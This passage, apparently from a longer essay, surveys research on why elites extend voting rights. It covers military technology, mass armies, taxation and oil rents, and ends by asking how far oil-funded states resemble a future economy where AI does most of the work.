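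The assumption of a single, united elite is also a simplification. Acemoglu and Robinson sketch an alternative in which a middle class holds power some of the time and would gain from taxing the rich. It might give the poor the vote because a government of the poor would tax the rich too. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign of this in Britain, where most of the middle class feared that workers would tax them as well. *Why did the elites extend the suffrage* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) offers another explanation that needs no threat of revolution. Politicians can win a small electorate with favours to particular groups, but these become too expensive as the electorate grows, so politicians compete by offering public goods instead. Most of the elite may prefer that, even if it means sharing the vote. This resembles selectorate theory, except that some of the people in power want the coalition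 to grow.

Acemoglu and Robinson say that their model does not cover socialist dictatorships or some African regimes, because these did not govern in the interests of the rich. Who would use a new means of control, and for what, may differ where the rulers are party officials or soldiers.

Rulers also make mistakes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports two tests of the theory with conflicting results. Haggard and Kaufman examined about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. More than half involved the kind of conflict over distribution that the theory requires, and no rival theory did better. Treisman looked at 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800. Popular mobilisation came before at least three quarters of them, but he judged that the elite had chosen democracy deliberately in only about a third, and that rulers had blundered in the rest. The Academy objects that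 he defined mistakes very broadly. He also counted a case against the theory whenever one authoritarian elite had replaced another before the transition, which happened in nearly half his sample. Even so, his finding that mobilisation usually came first supports the idea that pressure matters, and his doubts are mostly about whether rulers understood what they were doing.

The basic model also assumes that having the vote means having power. Acemoglu and Robinson dropped this assumption in a later paper, in which an elite that loses formal power spends more on keeping actual power. Their example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept the plantations and the cheap labour through intimidation, violence and laws that made it hard for workers to leave, and later took the vote away from the former slaves. If an elite can do this, the vote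 is a much weaker guarantee than the basic model implies.

The largest omission may be organisation. A revolt needs a minimum number of people, and each risks losing their job, going to prison or being killed. If it succeeds, those who stayed at home benefit too, so each person has a reason to let others take the risk. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in 1965. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid it in their 2000 paper by assuming that rebels can exclude everyone else from the gains, and in their book they treat it as something citizens must solve before the elite has any reason to worry. Rulers in one country can therefore have much more reason to fear a revolt than rulers in another with the same weapons and inequality, if the poor in the first have unions or other groups that can bring enough people out at the same time.

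## Have weapons and armies decided who gets a say?

People who want to resist a ruler have to organise first, and rulers usually try to stop them. But war gives a ruler a reason to organise people himself. He brings large numbers of them together in an army, arms them and trains them to act as a group, and they may later use what they have learned to make demands. Many writers have therefore looked for the origins of political rights in armies, especially in how many people they needed and who could afford the equipment.

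In book VI of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that land suited to cavalry tends to produce a strong oligarchy, because the country's safety then depends on horses and only the rich can keep them. He thought heavy infantry led to a somewhat broader oligarchy, since its soldiers needed enough money for armour, while light infantry and navies, which drew on the poor, favoured democracy. Athenian rowers helped defeat the Persian fleet at Salamis in 480 BC, and Aristotle wrote elsewhere in the *Politics* that the victory strengthened democracy in Athens.

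Aristotle did not think the type of army determined who ruled. In the civil conflicts of his day, light troops often beat cavalry and heavy infantry, so an oligarchy that recruited its light troops from the poor was creating a force that could overthrow it. He advised oligarchs to train their own sons as light infantry.

A working paper by Kumagai extends the point about horses. It argues that only wealthy people could afford them, and that these people used them to gain political power and then built autocratic institutions to protect their position. This may be right for farming societies, but the cost of a horse depends on the supply of grass. On the Mongolian steppe nearly every herder could ride to war, and the Mongols still lived under khans. They fit the link between horses and autocracy, but the cost of horses can't explain why their rule was autocratic.

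The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned the idea into a general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He called the share of its population that a state uses in war the military participation ratio, and argued that social differences shrink when the ratio is high and grow when it is low. In his theory, military technology determines which ratio works best, and hard wars push states towards it. Andreski also considered how easily armed men can suppress everyone else. He was mainly explaining inequality, though, and a state can make its people more equal without letting them choose the government.

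Boix's chapter *Warfare* contrasts producers, who live by working, with bandits, who live by force. In his account, monarchies spread and republics became rarer as bandits got better at war and as producers had more to lose by leaving their work to fight. Boix warns that this is hard to test, because weapons and military organisation affect each other. An army with horses, for example, is likely to develop cavalry and fast-moving tactics. If kings were more common where armies rode, the cause could be the price of horses, the tactics, or open country that suited both the horses and the tactics.

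### Orwell's forecast

The best-known version of the argument is George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima. Orwell proposed that ages tend to be despotic when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that a cheap, simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He allowed for exceptions, and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody can counter it.

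In his account, the musket was effective and almost any country could make it, which made the American and French revolutions possible. The rifle that replaced it was more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so even Boers and Tibetans could fight for their independence. Every later development in weapons favoured governments and industrial countries. Only five states could fight a large war in 1939, and only three could by 1945.

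Orwell thought the atomic bomb was likely to make this worse. If it had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have ended either the centralised police state or civilisation. But building it took a huge industrial effort, so he expected two or three super-states, each ruled by a self-elected oligarchy, to divide the world and tacitly agree not to bomb one another. Their people would lose all power to revolt.

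Orwell was right about relations between the great powers. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, no nuclear state has used one against another, and only nine states have nuclear weapons eighty years after he wrote. But he was wrong about the people he thought would have no hope. Within thirty years, nearly all the European colonies in Asia and Africa were independent. Vietnamese and Algerian fighters forced out France, and Afghan fighters outlasted first the Soviet army and then American-led forces. These fighters often depended on rifles and mines, which fits Orwell's rule about cheap weapons, although foreign governments also gave some of them heavier arms.

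The rule fits the history of democracy less well. In the four decades before 2016, the most powerful weapons were also the most expensive ever made, yet the number of democracies more than doubled. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its tens of thousands of nuclear warheads did not help its leaders keep it together. Orwell had seen nothing that would upset the balance between the super-states except slow changes in population.

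Orwell paid too little attention to where governments can use a weapon. A government can't drop a hydrogen bomb on a crowd in its own capital without destroying much of what it wants to rule. It still needs police and soldiers for domestic disputes. So who gets a say may depend less on the price of the most powerful weapon than on the price of weapons that can control a crowd.

Someone who picks the dominant weapon after seeing which governments survived can make Orwell's rule fit any period. For example, a defender of Orwell could say, perhaps correctly, that conscripts with rifles were still the dominant weapon for most of the Cold War, because every large state kept millions of them.

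### Competition between states

Orwell was mostly concerned with whether people can fight their own government. *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in International Studies Quarterly (2024), is about pressure from other states. No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to keep up with its rivals. New technology changes which internal arrangements make a state strong. States with unsuitable arrangements lose wars, lose influence or copy the winners. In time, most surviving states have arrangements that suit the technology, even if nobody planned it.

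In the bargaining model, an elite shares power because its own people threaten it. Competition between states could lead to the same result without any threat from below, if sharing power makes a state stronger. It could equally lead to the opposite result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, quotes the three researchers' conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The researchers add that a technology that seems beneficial may leave people worse off by making unequal states more competitive.

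The strength of this effect depends on the size of the advantage and how long competition lasts. Suppose two states start equally strong and one gains 1 per cent a year on the other because its institutions suit the technology better (the numbers are the author's own). After a century it is 2.7 times as strong. If it gains only 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 1.1 times as strong, and a good ally or a defensible mountain border would matter more. A war can also destroy the better-suited state long before its advantage has grown much.

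Democracies seem to have had an advantage in war. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam counted wars between states since 1816 and found that democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started and dictatorships 60 per cent. Von Knebel mentions one likely reason, that democratic leaders choose their wars more carefully because they face open opposition and lose office if they fail. But that doesn't explain why democracies also won 63 per cent of the wars in which they were attacked, compared with 34 per cent for dictatorships. We can't tell from these figures how much democracy itself contributed, because attackers choose their targets and many democracies were rich and had strong allies.

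The history behind the selection argument begins with bronze. Bronze needs tin, which is scarce, so bronze-age armies depended on long-distance trade that palaces could control. Chariots also required trained horses, skilled craftsmen and full-time crews. Kings with a small warrior class ruled Egypt and Mycenaean Greece, which fits the argument. But in the nineteenth century BC, the king of the trading city of Assur shared power with a city assembly.

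Iron ore is much more common than the tin needed to make bronze. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued in the 1940s that cheap iron democratised war as well as farming, since ordinary farmers could now own good weapons. The Greek cities and the Roman Republic fit his argument, because men who fought on foot had some part in government there. The Assyrian Empire is a counterexample, since it equipped large armies with iron but was thoroughly despotic.

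China is a harder case for the view that mass armies lead to democracy. Between the fifth and third centuries BC, rival Chinese kingdoms replaced aristocrats in chariots with huge armies of peasant infantry. The kingdom of Qin went furthest. It weakened the hereditary nobility, promoted commoners for success in battle, and had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. This fits the selection argument very well, and Andreski's view that wide participation in war reduces social differences. But the peasants got no say in government. Qin needed their service, and got it with land, rank and harsh punishments.

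In medieval Europe the advantage moved to armoured cavalry. A knight needed several horses, mail and years of training, which took the income of an estate, so military power belonged largely to landowners. Still, discipline and good ground could make up for cheap equipment. At Courtrai in 1302, before guns mattered much in battle, Flemish townsmen on foot defeated French knights.

Gunpowder helped commoners against nobles, but it also helped kings against both. With a musket and a few weeks of training, a commoner could kill a knight, but only a wealthy king could afford enough cannon to knock down castles. The Ottoman sultans and the Prussian kings had muskets too, and their subjects did not get the revolutions that Orwell credits to that weapon. A cheap weapon gives people a chance against their rulers only if the rulers can't confiscate it. In Japan, where peasants had fought with guns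 in the civil wars of the sixteenth century, the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered them in 1588 to hand over their weapons.

Railways, factories and government records later allowed states to raise armies of millions. Competition with other states made Japan copy their mass armies quickly. The American navy forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and fifteen years after the first warships arrived, reformers had overthrown the old government. They introduced conscription in 1873. But when Japan elected its first parliament in 1890, only about 1 per cent of the population could vote, and men did not all get the vote until 1925, half a century after conscription began.

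*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition produces larger but more decentralised empires where states are far apart, and larger, more centralised states where they are crowded together and independence is worth having. The study also questions the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that war made rulers extract more from their subjects. It argues that leaders try to maximise their resources with or without war, because they have rivals at home.

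A type of state could also spread without winning wars. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) examines why territorial states displaced the city-states and leagues of towns that existed alongside them in late medieval Europe. Territorial states standardised things like weights and measures, which helped their economies and therefore their armies. They also preferred to deal with other states that had fixed borders and a ruler who could make binding agreements. They refused to treat other kinds of organisation as equals, and an organisation could disappear because its neighbours no longer recognised it.

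### The stirrup

Historians have argued over armoured cavalry more than any other stage of the sequence. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup. A rider with stirrups could hold a lance tightly under his arm and strike with the combined weight of man and horse without falling off. White thought the stirrup reached the Franks early in the eighth century and that their ruler, Charles Martel, understood its value. To pay for the new cavalry, Martel took land from the Church and gave it to men who promised to fight on horseback. Grants of land in return for military service then became the basis of medieval society.

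White's book was very popular, but specialists attacked nearly every step of its argument. In a 1963 review, Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton complained that it drew deductions from "scanty evidence about the progress of technology" (quoted in *Technological determinism*, an anonymous online essay). White had argued that the English at Hastings in 1066 owned stirrups but still fought on foot, and lost to Normans who used them properly. Sawyer and Hilton replied that English and Norman methods of fighting may not have been very different.

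Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Martel's wars were largely sieges and infantry battles, and that archaeologists had found few stirrups in Frankish graves of the period. Other historians believe horsemen began holding the lance under the arm in the late eleventh century, more than three hundred years after Martel seized the land. The Chinese and the Byzantines had stirrups before the Franks did, but stirrups did not lead to feudalism in either place. Susan Reynolds argued in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994) that later lawyers had invented much of the feudal system that White was trying to explain.

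Heavy cavalry may still have had political effects. A warrior who needs the income of an estate will have a different relationship with his ruler from one who needs only a spear. But White's account was more specific, and historians could check its dates. The claims about bronze and iron are vaguer and the records much poorer, so the lack of a similar dispute over them is not a good reason to trust them more.

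Steven Walton's *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) suggests that military historians can fall into technological determinism without noticing. They write about tactics, leaders and soldiers' experience, which makes technology look like only one factor among many, even when their explanation depends mainly on it.

### Did soldiers win the vote?

The evidence is better for the past two centuries. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to find out whether mass armies came from the French Revolution, with its idea of the citizen-soldier, or from technology. They found little sign that the Revolution permanently raised the share of people in the army. The important change was the railway, which could carry large forces to the front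 and keep them supplied. According to the historian Michael Howard, the German states sent about 460,000 men to the French border in eighteen days in 1870. Armies shrank again in the late twentieth century, when missiles and guided weapons could destroy targets precisely from a distance.

This is good evidence for one part of the argument, that technology affects how many soldiers a state wants, but much weaker evidence about what the soldiers get in return. Von Knebel cites the study for the claim that leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights, but the study's statistical tests are about the size of armies, not the vote.

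Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni propose a reason for the link in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). A conscript army is useful only if the conscripts fight hard, and officers can't watch all of them. Suppose a soldier will fight hard only if he expects to gain more than 4 by it, and that if the whole army fights hard, its chance of victory rises by 40 percentage points (the numbers are again the author's own). If the elite promises him a reward of 12 after a victory and he trusts the promise, his expected gain is 4.8, so he fights hard. If he thinks there is only an even chance that the elite will keep its promise, his expected gain is 2.4, so he doesn't. The vote makes the promise credible, as it does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

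A constant threat from abroad, like a constant threat of revolt at home, can make it unnecessary for an elite to extend the vote. The elite will soon need the same soldiers again, so they can trust its promises of money. If the threat from abroad is small, the elite doesn't need to offer them anything. The vote is therefore most likely to spread when the threat is moderate, and a state in constant danger might have an enormous army and never extend the vote.

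The model is theoretical, and the historical cases in the paper illustrate it more than they test it. The simplified example also treats the army as one person, although each soldier has the same reason as each rebel to let others take the risks. Armies deal with this through comradeship, training and punishing deserters, and a dictator can use all three.

Britain fits the theory well. In February 1918, nine months before the end of the First World War, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. The electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. Parliament also linked voting to military service by letting men who had served in the war vote at 19 and taking the vote from conscientious objectors for five years.

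Prussia fits this pattern badly. It introduced universal military service in 1814, but from 1849 to 1918 its parliamentary elections divided voters into three classes by how much tax they paid. The richest 4 or 5 per cent of voters had as much influence as the poorest 80 per cent or so. For over a century Prussia had one of the most effective conscript armies in Europe without giving its soldiers an equal vote in state elections, and it changed the system only after losing a war. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s.

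Von Knebel's observation that most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars therefore has several possible explanations. Governments may have rewarded soldiers with the vote, as in Britain. Defeat may have destroyed the old government, as in Germany in 1918. The winners may have imposed new institutions, as the Americans did in Japan after 1945. Only the first explanation clearly depends on mass armies, because a government can also collapse or be occupied after losing a war fought by professionals or machines.

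Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) studies extensions of the vote around the world since the first representative institutions. He concludes that poorer men won the vote by fighting for it, as elites gave way under the threat of revolution. Women mostly gained it when parties that were already competing for the votes of different classes expected to benefit from women's suffrage. These findings support the bargaining model more than the idea that governments were rewarding soldiers. The two explanations overlap, however, because mass armies can make revolutions much more dangerous. Germany's revolution of November 1918, for example, began with a sailors' mutiny.

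Research on taxation gives Andreski stronger support. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage followed twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they mobilised millions for war. Extending the vote did not have this effect by itself. They argue that conscription persuaded people that the rich should pay more tax if the poor were risking their lives. Mass war may therefore have changed what governments did for ordinary people more than it changed who could vote.

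Privately owned guns have a much weaker connection with democracy than mass armies do. The Small Arms Survey estimated that in 2017 there were about 120 civilian guns per 100 people in the United States, 53 in Yemen and fewer than 1 in Japan. Von Knebel mentions Libya, which had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 still needed NATO's air forces. Defenders of private guns reply that citizens don't have to win, because a government may hold back if crushing them would do it too much harm. This is reasonable, and comparing countries can't easily refute it, since successful deterrence leaves no battle to count. Still, Yemen and Japan show that widespread gun ownership is neither enough for a stable democracy nor necessary for one.

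People have gained more leverage from serving as soldiers than from owning guns. A government that relies on its soldiers is in serious trouble if they refuse to fight, but it does not need people just because they own guns.

### How much choice do societies have?

Critics often call this line of thought technological determinism, the view that technology decides how societies develop. White himself rejected that view, writing that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Dafoe agreed that technology only opens the door, but said that military and economic competition then forces people through it. Many groups can ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to gain an advantage. The others must then adopt it or lose resources to that group.

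Dafoe called this idea military-economic adaptationism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that what we find depends on the scale we study. A historian of one workshop or ministry will find people arguing, improvising and choosing between designs, while someone who compares whole states over several centuries will find that those that turned down a major military advantage often no longer exist. *Gradual Disempowerment* summarises this as saying that people can make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time, but competition limits those choices in the long run.

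If Dafoe is right, societies should have more choice when they face less competition. Some evidence supports this. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of data and finds that states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among many states than when a few dominated. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the speed of adoption. Governments that worried about foreign rivals also did more to promote new technology.

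After Japan's civil wars ended, the Tokugawa shoguns restricted gun-making and kept most foreigners out, and Japanese military technology changed little for two centuries. Farmers still used many guns to hunt and to protect their crops, so the claim people sometimes make that Japan gave up the gun is wrong. The shoguns could neglect new weapons because they had no strong rival at home and few threats from abroad, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

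Winner's essay, which sorts technologies by whether their design leaves political options open, helps to explain what Orwell missed about the bomb. A technology can require obedience from the people who operate it without requiring it from everyone else. Winner thought nuclear weapons require a strict chain of command, because nobody can safely let a committee or a crowd decide when to use them, but he also noted that democracies try to stop this hierarchy from spreading to the rest of society. The United States has given its president sole authority to order a nuclear strike since the early Cold War, and it still holds elections.

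The same is true of the mass army. By 1914, competition seems to have left European great powers little choice but to have one. But they could get their soldiers to serve in different ways. Britain extended the vote. Prussia combined patriotism and an unequal vote with strict discipline, and the Soviet Union later relied on party officials and terror. All three armies fought hard for years. When several political systems can use a technology about equally well, competition between states will not decide which one a state adopts, but laws, movements and leaders can. If only one system can use it well, states that choose another will be at a growing disadvantage.

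States can also agree to give up a weapon together, so that none is left at a disadvantage. They did this with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

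## Do states that do not need their people's taxes give them less say?

Governments need money as well as soldiers, and their need for taxes may give people leverage over them even in peacetime. Charles I ruled England without a parliament for eleven years, but had to call one in 1640 because he could not raise enough money on his own authority for a war with the Scots. Many historians trace representative government in England and France to disputes like this, in which rulers sought more tax from people who wanted more control.

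A ruler has to concede more when people can keep their income from him, as in the early democracies that Stasavage describes. Merchants can do this by moving their money, and skilled workers by emigrating or working less. Suppose, for illustration, that merchants with a combined income of 1,000 will leave if the ruler takes more than 20 per cent, because they expect him to waste the money. He can then raise at most 200. If they could approve the budget, they would accept 30 per cent, because they would get harbours and courts in return, and he would raise 300. A ruler with no other income gives up sole control of 200 to gain another 100. If he also receives 2,000 from an oilfield, he has to give up sole control of 2,200 for the same 100, so he has little reason to agree.

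The argument assumes that taxpayers will ask for a say in return, which they don't always do. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

### States that live on rent

Economists use "rent" to mean income well above the cost of production. A rentier state is funded mainly by rent rather than by taxes on its people's work. The usual definition comes from *The Rentier State* (1987), edited by the economist Hazem Beblawi and the political scientist Giacomo Luciani. For Beblawi, foreigners must pay the rent, the government must receive it directly, and only a few people must produce it while the majority distribute or spend it. Luciani counted a state as rentier if it got more than 40 per cent of its revenue from oil or other foreign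 sources and its spending was a large part of the economy.

By Beblawi's definition, copper can support a rentier state, just as oil can. Coffee usually can't, because growing it takes many workers and most of the money goes to private growers and traders. Money that emigrants send home doesn't count as rent to the state either, because their families receive it.

A government with this kind of income can leave people untaxed, so that fewer of them ask what it does with the money. Ross also describes several other ways oil might keep a government in power. The government can spend oil money on public jobs, favours and more soldiers. It can also use the money to keep businesses and associations dependent on the state, so that no independent group becomes strong enough to demand rights. Even without any plan by the ruler, oil can make a country rich without giving many people the education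 and specialised jobs that would help them organise and bargain.

### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil exports, relative to the size of the economy, went with a fall of about half a point in the democracy score over five years. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, which fits Beblawi's definition.

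Ross had less success explaining the effect. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. Government consumption accounted for 7 per cent and military spending for 6 per cent. These figures come from different samples and may overlap, but even their sum would leave more than two thirds of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. These results give the argument about taxes some support, but taxes seem to explain only a small part of oil's effect.

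A more serious problem is that oil states differ from other states in many ways that nobody has measured. One remedy is a fixed-effects model, which compares each country only with itself to see whether it becomes less democratic as its oil income rises. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he used such a model, although most of his other variables were no longer significant either.

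In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) mainly compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also examined each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, only eight seemed to become less democratic, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed neither pattern. They concluded that earlier researchers had mistaken lasting differences between countries for an effect of oil.

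Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. The data from most of those two centuries contain little information about oil's effects. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars), compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when oil-producing countries nationalised the industry or forced better terms. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

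When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to differ before and after about 1980, they found no harm to democracy in the earlier period and clear harm in the later one, even when comparing each country with itself over time. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries. Many of the oil states among them became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so faster, so judging oil's effect requires comparing the two groups.

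This reply seems mostly right, and it is good evidence for the fiscal argument, because oil seems to have mattered only once governments received most of the money. But the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the date chosen for the change. With 1980 as the date, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if the date is 1984. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause, because the data on it are poor. Oil prices rose steeply in the same decade, which would have enriched these governments even without nationalisation.

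If oil money keeps autocrats in power, their hold on power should weaken when it runs short. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in much of the world at the time, which makes that number less impressive, but their democracy scores also rose relative to the general trend among these oil producers. The relative rise was about 9 points out of 100 after fifteen years, and about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. As the theory predicts, government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. The oil producers still remained much less democratic than countries without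 oil.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that the field may be further from consensus than it was a decade earlier. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), in *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, examined 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, and whether they found that oil harmed democracy depended on what else they controlled for. Latin America doesn't fit the theory. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that its oil-rich countries had been more democratic than their neighbours, and its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning argues that a government with oil can pay for schools and pensions without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from poor voters. In very unequal countries, this could outweigh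 the help that oil gives to autocrats.

There is more agreement on the narrower claim that oil helps authoritarian governments last. In their recent conference paper *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson report that scholars still disagree about whether a political curse exists, but that substantial evidence shows large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Ross's later review of the research, as summarised in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reaches the same conclusion about oil and authoritarian governments. Some of the scholars Brooks and Kurtz cite go further and argue that oil stabilises whatever kind of government is in place.

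### Norway and Kuwait

If oil tends to preserve existing governments, it matters a great deal whether democracy came before the oil. Norway had a constitution from 1814, a government that answered to parliament from 1884, and votes for women as well as men from 1913. It began producing oil in 1971. By then it had parties, unions and a working tax system, and elected politicians decided what to do with the oil money. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, saves the state's oil income in a public fund, and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund each year. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their work and spending.

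Kuwait's rulers used to depend on merchants who had grown rich from pearls and trade. In 1938 the merchants made the ruler accept an elected council. But a foreign oil company was already paying him, drillers struck oil that same year, and he dissolved the council within months. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whom Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, which is unusual among the Gulf monarchies. But the emir still chooses the prime minister, and emirs have suspended parliament three times, most recently in 2024 for up to four years.

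Norway was also a rich industrial country by 1971, and it relied on oil much less than Kuwait did. In 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of GDP in Norway and 46 per cent in Kuwait. Ross's estimates suggest that oil harms democracy less in richer countries. In a country of twenty million people with an average income of $800, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points out of 10. If the average income were $8,000, the drop would be only 0.16 points.

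Democracy can also come after oil. Venezuela exported oil under dictators from the 1920s, became a democracy in 1958 and remained one for about four decades, before Hugo Chávez and then Nicolás Maduro dismantled it. So whether oil or democracy comes first doesn't determine whether a country will be democratic. Still, Norway shows that a democracy can receive a large income that few of its people work to produce, at least if voters control that income from the start.

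### Does industrial growth bring democracy?

If oil wealth fails to bring democracy because it doesn't educate people or give them skilled jobs, growth that does both should be more favourable to democracy. Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that it was. After the Second World War, 75 per cent of countries in the richest fifth were democracies, compared with 9 per cent in the poorest two fifths.

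Boix thinks only some industrial growth helped. Early factories replaced artisans with unskilled workers on low wages, which increased inequality and conflict, and voting, where it existed, was limited to well-off men. The assembly line and the electric motor later created demand for semi-skilled and skilled workers, whose wages rose. In the rich countries around the North Atlantic, the Gini coefficient (0 when all incomes are equal, 1 when one person has all the income) fell from about 0.5 or higher in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 in the mid-twentieth. Boix adds that people mind a tax less as they get richer, so growth also made wealthy people more willing to accept election results.

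The link between wealth and democracy could have other causes. Democracy may make countries richer, and von Knebel cites an estimate that GDP per person rises by about 20 per cent after a country democratises. Or something in the distant past may have made some countries both rich and democratic. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared tested this with the kind of comparison that Haber and Menaldo later used for oil. They found that countries whose incomes grew faster between 1960 and 2000 did not democratise more than others. The same was true of a smaller group of countries with data going back to 1875. They concluded that societies had set out on different paths centuries ago, some leading to both prosperity and democracy and others to neither.

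Boix replied in *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), using data that began in the early nineteenth century and covered many more countries. He found that rising income did make democracy more likely within countries, although the effect depended on what the great powers would allow. Czechoslovakia, for example, was rich enough for democracy long before the Soviet Union stopped preventing it. Many rich countries were also fully democratic by 1960, so growth after that date could hardly make them more so. (The finding that democracies seldom collapse once they are rich is a separate matter, and both sides can accept it.)

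Both disputes depend on which years researchers study. Researchers who study two centuries can miss an effect of oil that began in the 1970s, and those who study only forty years may miss an effect of income that takes generations. Boix is more convincing about which period to study, but a comparison within countries still can't show whether the money or the skilled work mattered. The contingency claim is right only if the work mattered. Oil states give that view some support, because they became rich without needing many skilled workers and mostly did not become democracies.

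### How far oil states resemble an economy run by machines

Writers on AI, including von Knebel, often cite the Gulf states because their governments became rich without depending on their citizens' work. These states show that a government with enough income of its own can avoid democracy for decades, even while its citizens live well. They are much weaker evidence that an established democracy would fall if it no longer needed its people's work. No country has gone through that change, and an economy run by machines would differ from an oil economy in several ways.

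Oil fields can't be moved abroad, which is why governments could take them from foreign companies. AI software is easy to copy, and a company can run it from another country, although data centres and power stations are harder to move. A government might therefore have to bargain with the owners of AI, as earlier rulers did with merchants. That would limit the government's power, but it would not give people who owned no machines much say.

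The oil industry has also employed few people from the start, so most citizens of the Gulf never had the bargaining power that industrial workers gained elsewhere. Automation, by contrast, would take work from people who already have unions, parties and votes, and who would probably use them to resist. Even a small workforce can be powerful while it is hard to replace. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah, despite his heavy spending on the army.

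The Gulf states do need workers, but most of them come from abroad. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten of Qatar's residents and do most of the work in private companies, but they can't vote, and the government can deport them. For the citizens, this is perhaps the closest thing today to an economy run by machines. The foreigners' position is also a warning about relying on economic usefulness for protection, because the country could not function without them and they still have very little power.

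Oil income falls when wells run dry or prices collapse, and Andersen and colleagues found that governments tended to become more democratic as production declined. Income from machines might keep growing, so a government that relied on it might never face the shortage of money that has forced some oil states to make concessions.

Finally, oil states sell to foreign economies that still need workers. Wages and profits earned there pay for the oil, and factories and universities there supply much of what the oil states don't produce themselves. If machines did most of the work everywhere, no such outside economy would exist. Governments would have to live on what their own machines produced or on trade with other automated economies. Oil states have also relied on other countries' soldiers. Kuwait helped pay for the war that drove out Iraq's army in 1991, but it needed an American-led coalition,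 with about half a million American troops, to fight it.

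## What would change if AI did most of the work?

The Gulf states grew rich without needing most of their citizens' labour. Industrial countries did need it, and Garfinkel's argument about automation begins with how this affected their elites. Industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because factories are harder to divide up than land and easier to move abroad. They also gained something from tax-funded schools. Refusing reform was riskier for them than for landlords, because workers crowded into cities could easily gather, and long supply chains made unrest expensive.

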